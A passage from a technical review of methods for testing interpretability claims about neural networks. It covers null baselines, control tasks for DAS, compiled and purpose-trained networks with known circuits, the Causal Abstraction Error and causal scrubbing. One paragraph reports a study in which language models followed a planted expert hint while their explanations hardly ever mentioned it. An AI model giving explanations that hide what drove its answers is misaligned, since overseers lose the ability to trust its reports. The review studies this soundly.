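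1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports the causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one;
4. test each core assumption, show how the result changes if it fails, or say what evidence would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

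For DAS, one such assumption is that the search has found a real alignment and not one that training created. A high IIA can't establish this. Lin and Liu distinguish validating an explanation from identifying the correct one.

They examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five papers treated a score such as IIA or the size of an effect as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so partly. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the claim. These were Makelov and colleagues' paper on dormant pathways and Canby and colleagues' paper on the reliability of causal probing, both critiques of existing methods.

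The audit is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves, and one person rated them. In a larger check, two people rated 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions, but they read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The two raters also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26). Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

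The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, but it will only work if researchers do more than write a list. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the sections could become a formality, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate.

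## Null baselines and tests on new inputs

DAS returns the best alignment it can find, even if nothing in the network matches the high-level model. A null baseline measures how well the same search scores when there is nothing to find. The researcher sets up a situation in which the proposed explanation can't be true, runs the entire search there, and repeats this many times. If those runs often score as well as the original, the original score is weak evidence for the explanation.

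Each null run has to repeat the entire search, including picking the best result. Suppose a researcher runs DAS at 20 locations and reports the highest IIA. If each location independently had a 5% chance of beating some score by luck, at least one would beat it 64% of the time. The researcher therefore has to try all 20 locations in each null run and keep the best score.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

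In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and others argue that interpretability research has a similar problem. They ran film reviews through BERT with random weights and found several directions in its hidden states that correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove that result, but it wouldn't help when a score is far above guessing and still no better than an untrained network's.

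They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its risk L(e), the average error over those questions. For causal abstraction, the questions are interchange interventions and the allowed explanations are the possible alignments. The error is 1 if the network's answer differs from the high-level model's and 0 if they agree, so

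IIA = 1 − L(e).

A measured IIA is only an estimate of this quantity, because it comes from a sample of pairs and often from a search with a random starting point. Papers still usually report it as a single number.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies the missing intervals. If a researcher draws n pairs at random and fixes n in advance, then with 95% confidence the true IIA lies within

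√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one. For 1,000 pairs this is 0.043, so a measured 0.85 means somewhere between about 0.81 and 0.89. But researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes the interval too narrow. Asiaee therefore also gives intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest kind is more than twice as wide at 1,000 pairs (±0.095), though a version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

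The interval applies only to the kinds of inputs and swaps that the researcher sampled. Asiaee points out that swapping each coordinate with 10% probability is a much milder test than swapping each with 50% probability, so scores from the two tests support different claims.

### An IIA of 0.85 against 20 untrained networks

Suppose DAS finds an alignment with an IIA of 0.85 in a trained network. The researcher creates 20 copies of the network with fresh random weights, runs the full search on each, and gets scores from 0.58 to 0.83, with a median of 0.70. The test that Méloux and colleagues propose uses the formula

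p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of null runs. None of the 20 reached 0.85, so p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048. If two of them had reached it, p would be 3/21 ≈ 0.14.

The formula adds 1 because the trained network counts as one of the 21 networks. If training made no difference to the score, each would be equally likely to come first, so the trained one would do so one time in 21.

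With 20 null runs, 0.048 is also the lowest possible p-value, so an IIA of 0.99 would have given the same result. A hundred runs lower the limit to 1/101 ≈ 0.0099, but each run requires training a new alignment. It therefore helps to report the margin as well. Here the trained network's IIA is 0.15 above that of the typical untrained network, compared with 0.35 above the guessing rate of 0.50.

The p-value measures how surprising the score would be if the trained network were no different from the untrained ones, not the probability that the explanation is false. Two incompatible algorithms could both get a p-value of 0.048 on the same network. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat rival explanations as a separate problem that better estimates of uncertainty don't solve.

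### Choosing a null

The same formula works for other kinds of null. They differ in what the researcher changes:

| Null | What changes | What stays the same | False positive it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The weights | The network's design, the inputs, the high-level model and the search | The search builds the predicted behaviour out of random structure |
| Arbitrary labels | The answers that swaps should produce | The network, the inputs and the search | The search can attach any answers to a difference between inputs |
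| Wrong high-level model | The variable or the rules | The network, the task and the search | Rival explanations pass as easily |
| Random subspace | The directions that the swap copies | The network, the test pairs and the size of the subspace | Many of the swaps were bound to succeed |

### Untrained networks

An untrained network's later hidden states still contain plenty of information about the input words. The network gives each token its own random vector, and each layer adds to the running sum without erasing it.

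Méloux and colleagues measured how much this matters for probes, using 100 randomised networks for each test. Probes for positive and negative film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. The team also probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places, keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the last random layer still explained 38%. Probes on the trained model's last layers did significantly better than that.

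A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, and the network may still use it. The random-weight null shows only how much training added. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, calls random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null".

For causal methods, an untrained network can also be too easy a baseline to beat. DAS with linear maps usually finds little in an untrained network, because the network has no mechanism for the task that a swap could act on. Beating this baseline may therefore show only that the trained network can do the task, which its accuracy already shows. The carry worth 7 in Llama 3.1 8B would probably beat it, since a linear map is unlikely to make an untrained copy of Llama subtract 7 in response to a swap.

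### Control tasks for DAS

Arbitrary labels avoid this problem because the network stays the same. Arora and colleagues used them to test DAS in 2024, adapting the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang had designed for probes. In one of CausalGym's real tasks, the swap should change the model's output from "he" to "she" or the reverse. The control version replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", so a swap from a masculine source should make the model output "dog", which we wouldn't expect any model to have learned to do. Selectivity here is the difference between the swap's effects on the real and control tasks, whereas for probes it is the difference between accuracies.

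These are the results for three of the nine Pythia models, in log odds:

| Model size | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: difference of averages | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

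DAS had the largest raw effect at every size. On selectivity, it came first only in the three smallest models, and in two of those by a small margin. The linear probe led in the other six, and in the three largest DAS also fell behind the difference of averages. (These figures include the coding error that Tanyel and Ayvaz later found, which had lowered the simpler methods' scores.)

DAS can do the control task for the same reason it can find parasite features. It needs one direction that separates masculine from feminine inputs and another that raises "dog" over "give", and a large model has both.

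The new ranking needs careful interpretation, though, because the control task keeps the same two groups of inputs and only changes the answers. A probe is trained without the model's outputs, so it finds the same direction in both tasks. We have no particular reason to expect that direction to favour "dog" or "give", so there is almost nothing to subtract from the probe's raw effect. Its selectivity was even higher than its raw effect at all nine sizes. The low selectivity of DAS shows that the method could have created the effect it measured, which is a reason to distrust a high score. It doesn't show that the direction DAS found for "he" and "she" is worse than the probe's.

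Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, fitted directions to scrambled labels and compared them with random directions. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three models gave that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert. To test whether a model draws on its representation of the expert's choice while it writes the explanation, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in one model that predicted the choice with an R² of 0.95. In all three repetitions, intervening on this direction changed the explanation's next-word probabilities clearly more than intervening on a random direction of matching geometry did.

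Although this would normally count as a positive result, a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect, with edits of about the same size. The comparison with a random direction had not revealed this because the random direction had not been fitted. Eftekharizadeh also checked the sizes of the edits directly, since two directions of length one can still move a hidden state by different amounts.

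### Wrong high-level models

A deliberately wrong explanation is a more demanding baseline, because it can predict the right answers on ordinary inputs and still be false. When Sutter and colleagues tested the wrong "and/or" algorithm with linear maps, its IIA was 0.75 on one network and 0.65 on the other. They balanced the pairs so that half of the swaps should change the answer, which means a swap with no effect would score 0.50. An IIA of 0.75 on a task like this is therefore no reason to believe an algorithm, even though it is halfway between 0.50 and a perfect score.

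A high score for a wrong model isn't a false positive if that model is a less detailed version of the true one. A low score for an absurd model may be weak evidence of how a sensible rival would score. Testing only one wrong model also gives a single comparison score instead of a distribution. The carry experiment in *Parasite Features* came closer to a distribution by giving the carry every value from 1 to 10.

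### Random subspaces and random components

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, added random subspaces to the scores published for the MIB benchmark. One task is the carry, and another is the position of the correct option in a four-choice question. The table gives the average IIA over layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable and model | Random subspace | Whole-state patching | DAS |
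|---|---|---|---|
| Carry, Gemma 2 2B | 26 (26) | 29 (35) | 31 (35) |
| Carry, Llama 3.1 8B | 26 (26) | 35 (45) | 54 (65) |
| Position, Gemma 2 2B | 33 (33) | 44 (77) | 77 (93) |
| Position, Llama 3.1 8B | 33 (33) | 46 (68) | 77 (91) |

The random subspaces score about the same in every layer, as one would expect if those swaps had no effect and passed only when the answer wasn't supposed to change. For the carry, 26% is therefore a better baseline than 0%. In Gemma, DAS averages only five percentage points above that baseline.

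A random subspace is a very weak baseline, however. A random 50-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional state captures on average 1.2% of the squared difference between two states, so copying it will rarely change the model's output. It is also chosen without any search, whereas DAS searches for a subspace that works. In Llama, DAS beats the random subspace by 28 points on average, but that doesn't show whether the model uses a carry.

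Random components can be a tougher comparison. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, and proposes that six of its 16 attention heads account for most of its performance. With the other ten heads switched off, the network had an AUROC of 0.953. The same test on 200 random sets of six heads gave an average of 0.869, and eight of the sets did at least as well as the proposed one. By the formula above, p = 9/201 ≈ 0.045, so the proposed circuit is unusual, but other sets of six heads work as well.

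Random sets should match the proposed set in every respect except the property being claimed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for instance, compares groups of features that represent a concept with random groups of the same size and distribution across layers.

### What counts as a new input

A null baseline tests whether the search could have produced the score without a real mechanism. Testing on new inputs checks whether the alignment holds beyond the examples used to train it. How much this second test shows depends on how the new inputs differ from those examples.

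Testing on new pairs of inputs is the weakest test on new inputs. For example, there are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, so a researcher who draws 34,400 random training pairs will use each sum about eight times. Nearly every "new" pair will then consist of two sums already used to train the alignment. To prevent this, the researcher has to split the sums into training and test sets before pairing them.

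New templates change the wording, for example from "The sum of 27 and 64 is" to "27 plus 64 equals". New vocabulary changes the items, such as using numbers or names that never appeared in training. Testing on new vocabulary can reverse a conclusion. When Sutter and colleagues switched to new names, their flexible maps stopped working on an untrained language model.

New values of the variable are a harder test still. An alignment trained only on carries of 0 and 1 can be tested on 27 + 64 + 19, where the units column carries a 2. If the subspace holds the carry, copying its value from that sum into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 101. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might handle sums of three numbers differently.

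Researchers also have to avoid using the test inputs to make other decisions. If they choose the layer with the highest score on the test pairs, those pairs are no longer new. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three groups, one for building the method, one for choosing settings such as the layer, and one for a single final analysis. The choice of layer also didn't depend on how well the intervention worked at that layer.

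### Do learned alignments transfer?

When a trained subspace fails on new inputs, the pattern of failures can be informative. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the position of the correct option on questions with capital letters as labels, then froze the subspaces and changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both the base and the source, every swap worked. When only the source had digits, 92.4–95.8% of swaps worked. But when the base had digits, only 45.3–49.3% did, even though the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly.

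So the subspace can take the position from a question with digit labels but often can't control the answer to one. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the model doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the labels are digits. DAS and their own method gave similar results, so the training method doesn't seem to be the cause. An explanation based only on the capital-letter questions would have been too broad.

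They also tested school science questions that the model gets wrong. They trained one subspace to reproduce the model's own probabilities for the source question and another to produce the correct answer, then tested both on new questions. When the model was wrong about the source question, copying the first subspace transferred its wrong answer 85.9% of the time, and copying the second did so 72.1% of the time. This is useful evidence about the model's own state, because a swap that only supplied correct answers would fail on these questions.

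### Why a spurious alignment can generalise

An alignment can be spurious without being overfitted. The misleading direction in the three-neuron network works for every pair of numbers, so testing it on new inputs from the same task can't show that it is spurious.

Parasite features generalise for a similar reason. If one direction still separates the inputs and another still steers the output when the inputs are new, a map that joins the two directions will also keep working. Both regularities are real, and only the link between them is false. This would explain why the spurious carry alignment in Llama 3.1 8B also worked on new sums.

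An alignment can also generalise because it corresponds to something real in the network, even if the researcher has described it wrongly. Geiger and colleagues found a BERT subspace that holds two words. As long as later layers compare the words correctly, this subspace will behave like a representation of the relation between them, including on new pairs.

Sutter and colleagues left open why their flexible maps generalised. New inputs are most useful when the faithful explanation and the suspected spurious one predict different results. For a parasite feature, these would be inputs on which the separating direction no longer tracks the variable, or on which the steering direction no longer has its usual effect. To find such inputs, a researcher needs a specific hypothesis about what the alignment has combined, which a random held-out sample doesn't provide.

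## Checking the tests on systems whose mechanism is known

A test of faithfulness should accept true explanations and reject false ones. This is hard to check on an ordinary language model because nobody knows which explanations of it are true. For example, when DAS finds a low IIA for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, the search may have missed a real carry, or there may be no carry. Researchers therefore also try their tests on systems whose mechanism they know. Some plant a dormant pathway in a language model, but then they know the mechanism of only the part they added. Others have built entire networks with known mechanisms.

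### Programs compiled into transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. One of them reports, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. Tracr compiles it roughly as follows:

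1. Trace the program's variables. Here they are "is this token an x?" and the running share.
2. List the values each variable can take.
3. Turn each operation on a single position into a perceptron, and each operation that moves information between positions into an attention head. In this program, a perceptron checks for "x" and an attention head averages the results so far.
4. Assign these parts to layers in the order in which they depend on each other.
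5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and write the weights.

A researcher can then look up where each variable is stored and see whether a probe or DAS finds it.

Compiled networks are very different from trained ones, though. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* adds that they use only "hard" attention, in which a head attends to the tokens it selects and ignores the rest.

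Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (the average cosine similarity stayed around 0.8). The original used a separate coordinate for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer exactly described the compressed network.

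### Networks trained to follow a given circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) start with a circuit and train a network to follow it. They build on interchange intervention training, which makes the same swap in the network and in the high-level model, then adjusts the network's weights until the two outputs agree.

That method can leave other parts of the network involved in the computation. Suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2 in unit A, but its output is A + B − C, where B and C both equal x. The output is right for every x, and every swap of A has the predicted effect. But copying B from a run with x = 4 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 5 to 8, although B should have no effect.

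Gupta and colleagues add a training penalty for any change in the answer when they swap a part outside the circuit. They train until every swap in their validation data, inside or outside the circuit, gives the right answer. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

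The circuits may not fully explain the networks' behavior. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a part's output with its average, only parts in the circuit mattered. When they set the output to zero, parts outside the circuit mattered too. This second result is hard to interpret because, as they point out, many researchers consider setting outputs to zero unreliable.

Using these networks to evaluate IIA is also somewhat circular. Perfect IIA is one of the criteria for including them, so they can't show whether perfect IIA is enough. They are better suited to testing methods that search for circuits, which is how Gupta and colleagues use them.

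### Benchmarks on real language models

Other benchmarks use real language models whose mechanism is unknown. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can isolate one fact about a person, place or thing. Suppose a method identifies a feature as the place where Llama 2 7B stores a city's continent. Copying that feature from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

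*Cause* is the share of swaps that change the target fact as intended, and *Iso* is the share that leave other facts alone. The overall score is

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

A swap that copies everything about Tokyo would have a Cause near 1 and an Iso near 0, while a swap that does nothing would have the reverse. Both would score about 0.5, so that is the baseline. A perfect score may be impossible because the model may not store the facts separately. For example, a city's country determines its continent.

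The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, covers circuits and variables, and mostly uses IIA to score the variables. Low scores are ambiguous, as the carry's were. High scores are ambiguous too, because DAS is trained to produce the effects that IIA measures. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, entrants submitted an alignment map and a location, and the organisers again scored whether swaps changed the output as expected. These benchmarks compare methods under equal conditions, but they can't show that the winning method found the true mechanism.

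### Ten systems and their broken explanations

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, set out to test the tests themselves. They collected ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations, most of them from outside AI, and wrote the translation between the two levels by hand. They then broke each match on purpose, by changing the system, the explanation or the translation:

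| Low-level system | High-level explanation | One way they broke the match |
|---|---|---|
| Gas particles | Gas laws | Use the wrong exponent for temperature |
| Individual predators and prey | Equations for the two populations | Make prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
| Particles spreading along a line | One-dimensional heat equation | Set the rate of spreading to zero |
| Vibrating lattice | Two-dimensional heat equation | Make heat spread ten times too fast |
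| Simulated magnet | Standard model of magnetism (Ising) | Double the force between neighbours |
| Transformer compiled with Tracr | Program that ranks tokens | Reverse the ranking |
| Gene network in a fly embryo | A signal in one cell activates a gene in its neighbours | Look at cells that aren't neighbours |
| Wires of a two-bit adder | Numbers and carries | Invert the carry, then correct for it later |
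| Transistor voltages in an adder | Logic gates | Replace an XOR gate with OR |
| Transistors of the 6502 processor | Its gates or its instructions | Fix one bit at 0 |

They tried over thirty measures on these pairs, including output error, probe accuracy, measures of shared information and IIA. After rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1, they required an error of at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one. Measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating valid explanations from broken ones, while those based on outputs or on the information in internal states did not do so reliably.

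### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues also propose a new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It turns the condition τ(N after i) = H after ω(i) into an average error over random interventions i:

CAE = average over i of D(H after ω(i), τ(N after i)).

D is a distance, such as the squared difference, and is 0 when the two sides agree. The researcher can sample an intervention on the high-level model and find matching low-level values, or start with an intervention on the low-level system and translate it to the high-level model.

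Unlike IIA, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, so it would detect the error if copying a new ones sum into an addition problem gave the right answer but left the old carry in place. CAE can also set variables to values that no input produces, whereas IIA copies values from real runs.

The third difference is that CAE tests the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. In some trials, the researcher overwrites these unmapped parts with random values and leaves the high-level model unchanged. If those parts don't matter, the translated result should stay the same, and any change adds to the error.

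Suppose an explanation says that y copies m, and leaves out two other variables, a and b. In the real system, y is true if m is true or if exactly one of a and b is true. On normal inputs, a and b are both false, so the explanation is always correct. Setting a and b at random makes exactly one of them true half the time. If m is false half the time, the explanation fails in a quarter of trials.

### Six controlled failures

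That hidden backup path is one of six small cases that Méloux and colleagues built to compare the measures. In each, the broken explanation either predicts the same ordinary outputs as the valid one or fails only under particular interventions. The table shows which measures gave significantly different scores to the two explanations over 100 runs:

| Failure | What the system does | What the explanation gets wrong | IIA | CAE without disturbing unmapped parts | Full CAE |
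|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | An extra resource changes the final number of prey | Leaves out the resource | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Backup path | y is true if m is true or exactly one of a and b is | Leaves out a and b | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, then z = m + 3 | m = 3x, then z = ⅔m + 3 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Spurious mediator | x causes m and y separately | x causes m, which causes y | Caught | Caught | Caught |
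| Unreachable values | y is true if m is at least 2, but inputs only ever make m 0 or 2 | y is true if m is at least 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Wrong causal direction | x causes m, which causes y | x causes m and y separately | Missed | Caught | Caught |

IIA caught only two of the six. One that it missed was the wrong intermediate value. Copying m from a run with x = 4 gives z = 8 + 3 = 11 in the system and z = ⅔ × 12 + 3 = 11 in the explanation, so no swap can reveal the error. The value counts as wrong only because Méloux and colleagues fixed the translation, τ, in advance. If τ multiplied m by 1.5, the explanation would be correct. Researchers who use DAS usually leave a variable's scale open, so this miss matters less than it seems.

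The results for the last two failures are puzzling. If swaps copy values only from ordinary runs, they should not catch the unreachable values, because m is never 1 in that example. They should catch the wrong causal direction, where m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5. Copying m from x = 1 into x = 0 changes y from 2 to 5, while the explanation predicts no change. The published pattern may therefore depend on how the researchers implemented the swaps. By this reasoning, IIA would still catch two of the six failures, but they would be the spurious mediator and the wrong causal direction.

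The benchmark also gives limited evidence for disturbing unmapped parts, because most of its ten systems have none. The researchers either mapped each variable in those systems or set it aside as internal. In their appendix, they list only the two-bit adder and the gene network as exceptions, but elsewhere in it they say that the adder has no unmapped parts either. The evidence for this feature comes mainly from the hidden confounder and the backup path, which the researchers designed to need it. With the unreachable values, disturbing the unmapped parts slowed detection, because it sometimes raised the error of the valid explanation too.

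### How many interventions it takes

About 30 interventions were enough to separate valid from broken explanations in most of the systems. The gas needed more because its measurements were noisier.

The number of tests needed depends mainly on how rarely the explanation fails. If it is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, it takes roughly 3/p tests to have a 95% chance of finding the error. That is about 32 tests for an explanation of addition that fails only when the ones digits sum to 10, which happens in 9% of random sums, and about 3,000 for one that fails on one sum in a thousand.

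Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern on compiled transformers that rank between 2 and 15 tokens. The wrong explanation they tested failed only when the first token was the smallest, and the number of tests needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the list's length. They conclude that the size of the network doesn't matter much, but that conclusion applies only to errors that the chosen interventions can expose.

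CAE also takes the translation τ as given, and Méloux and colleagues admit that a sufficiently contrived translation can still pass. Their requirement that each low-level variable belong to at most one high-level variable helps, and so does intervening on several variables at once. The lookup table behind the prime-number explanation of addition is guaranteed to work only on swaps, so it might fail on random values. But CAE doesn't limit how complicated a translation can be, and a low error doesn't show that the explanation is good.

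### Causal scrubbing and local consistency

Other tests differ in which explanations they accept as true. *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* (Erik Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev, 2023) compares interchange interventions with two of these tests.

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes only changes that should have no effect if the explanation is right. For a part that supposedly holds the carry, it might replace the input 27 + 64 with 35 + 48, which also has a carry of 1. For parts that supposedly don't matter, it uses values from random inputs. It then checks whether the network's average performance stays the same.

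In Jenner's own proposal, locally consistent abstractions, the researcher checks an explanation one step at a time, without tracing effects all the way to the output. The researcher looks for a translation under which each high-level variable follows from the ones immediately before it, as the explanation predicts.

A small example shows how the tests can disagree. Suppose a network computes the carry twice, in c₁ and c₂, and outputs their average. It also has a unit n that is always 0 and affects nothing. Here are three explanations of it:

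| Explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only c₁ computes the carry, and the output copies it | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Every part simply stores all of its inputs | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| The output averages c₁ and c₂, and n checks whether the first number is prime | Accept | Accept | Reject |

In the top row, c₁ and c₂ agree on every real input, so the output equals c₁ and each step looks right. But changing c₁ alone moves the output only halfway, and giving c₂ a value from a random input makes the network less accurate.

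The explanation in the middle row is empty. It treats every detail of the input as mattering everywhere, so there are no changes that should have no effect for causal scrubbing to test, and causal scrubbing accepts it. The explanation in the bottom row contains an invented step. Tests that check only the output miss this step because nothing depends on n, but the local test catches it because no translation turns a constant 0 into "prime" or "not prime".

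The full definition of causal abstraction rejects all three because it compares every variable after every intervention. Causal scrubbing can be stricter in another way, because it copies any part that feeds into several routes through the network so that each route can receive a different input. A defender of the method replied in the comments that this copying makes it more expressive rather than stricter, and that the method doesn't have to be limited to changes that should have no effect.

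Jenner is unsure whether researchers should want the strictest test. Researchers who plan to edit hidden states need to know what interventions do, but if they only want to predict behaviour on real inputs, leaving c₂ out of an explanation is less clearly wrong. Still, an explanation that is supposed to describe the computation the network performs is incomplete if it leaves out half of the mechanism, even if the omission never causes a wrong prediction.

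### From small systems to language models

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that fails on their small networks won't work on the largest language models.

A method's failure on a small network with a known circuit doesn't settle how it will perform on a large one. Mueller and colleagues tested a method that measures the effect of each connection in a network by patching it. On an InterpBench-style network with a known circuit, it had the lowest AUROC of any method they tried (0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores). On the same task in GPT-2 Small, it found the circuits that best matched the full model's behaviour. The researchers had used fewer examples because the method is slow, which may explain the poor result. Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit,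 so the method's success there could also be misleading.

Artificial networks can also have quirks that favour some methods over others. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their networks, perhaps because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded. The small gradients may be why some methods that rely on gradients did badly.

Flaws that follow from a test's definition carry over to other networks more safely than rankings of methods do. For example, a test that compares only outputs will miss an invented step that doesn't affect the output, however large the network is.

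Applying CAE to a language model would be much harder than applying it to an adder. The benchmark's only neural network is a compiled transformer that ranks three tokens, and its explanation covers only the input tokens and output ranks, with no hidden step in between. In Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher would have to learn the translation, which would bring back the problem of flexible maps.

Disturbing the unmapped parts would be difficult too. If 50 of the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state stand for the carry, the rest still hold other information, such as the digits and the wording of the prompt. Overwriting the rest with noise would ruin the answer even if the carry explanation were true. To avoid this, the high-level model would have to include everything else the task needs from that layer. Random noise could also activate a dormant pathway. Taking the replacement values from real inputs,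 as causal scrubbing does, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

To make networks with known mechanisms more realistic, Gupta and colleagues suggest training each network to implement many circuits at once and assigning variables to subspaces rather than whole attention heads. Researchers could then check whether DAS finds the right subspace among many used for other computations.
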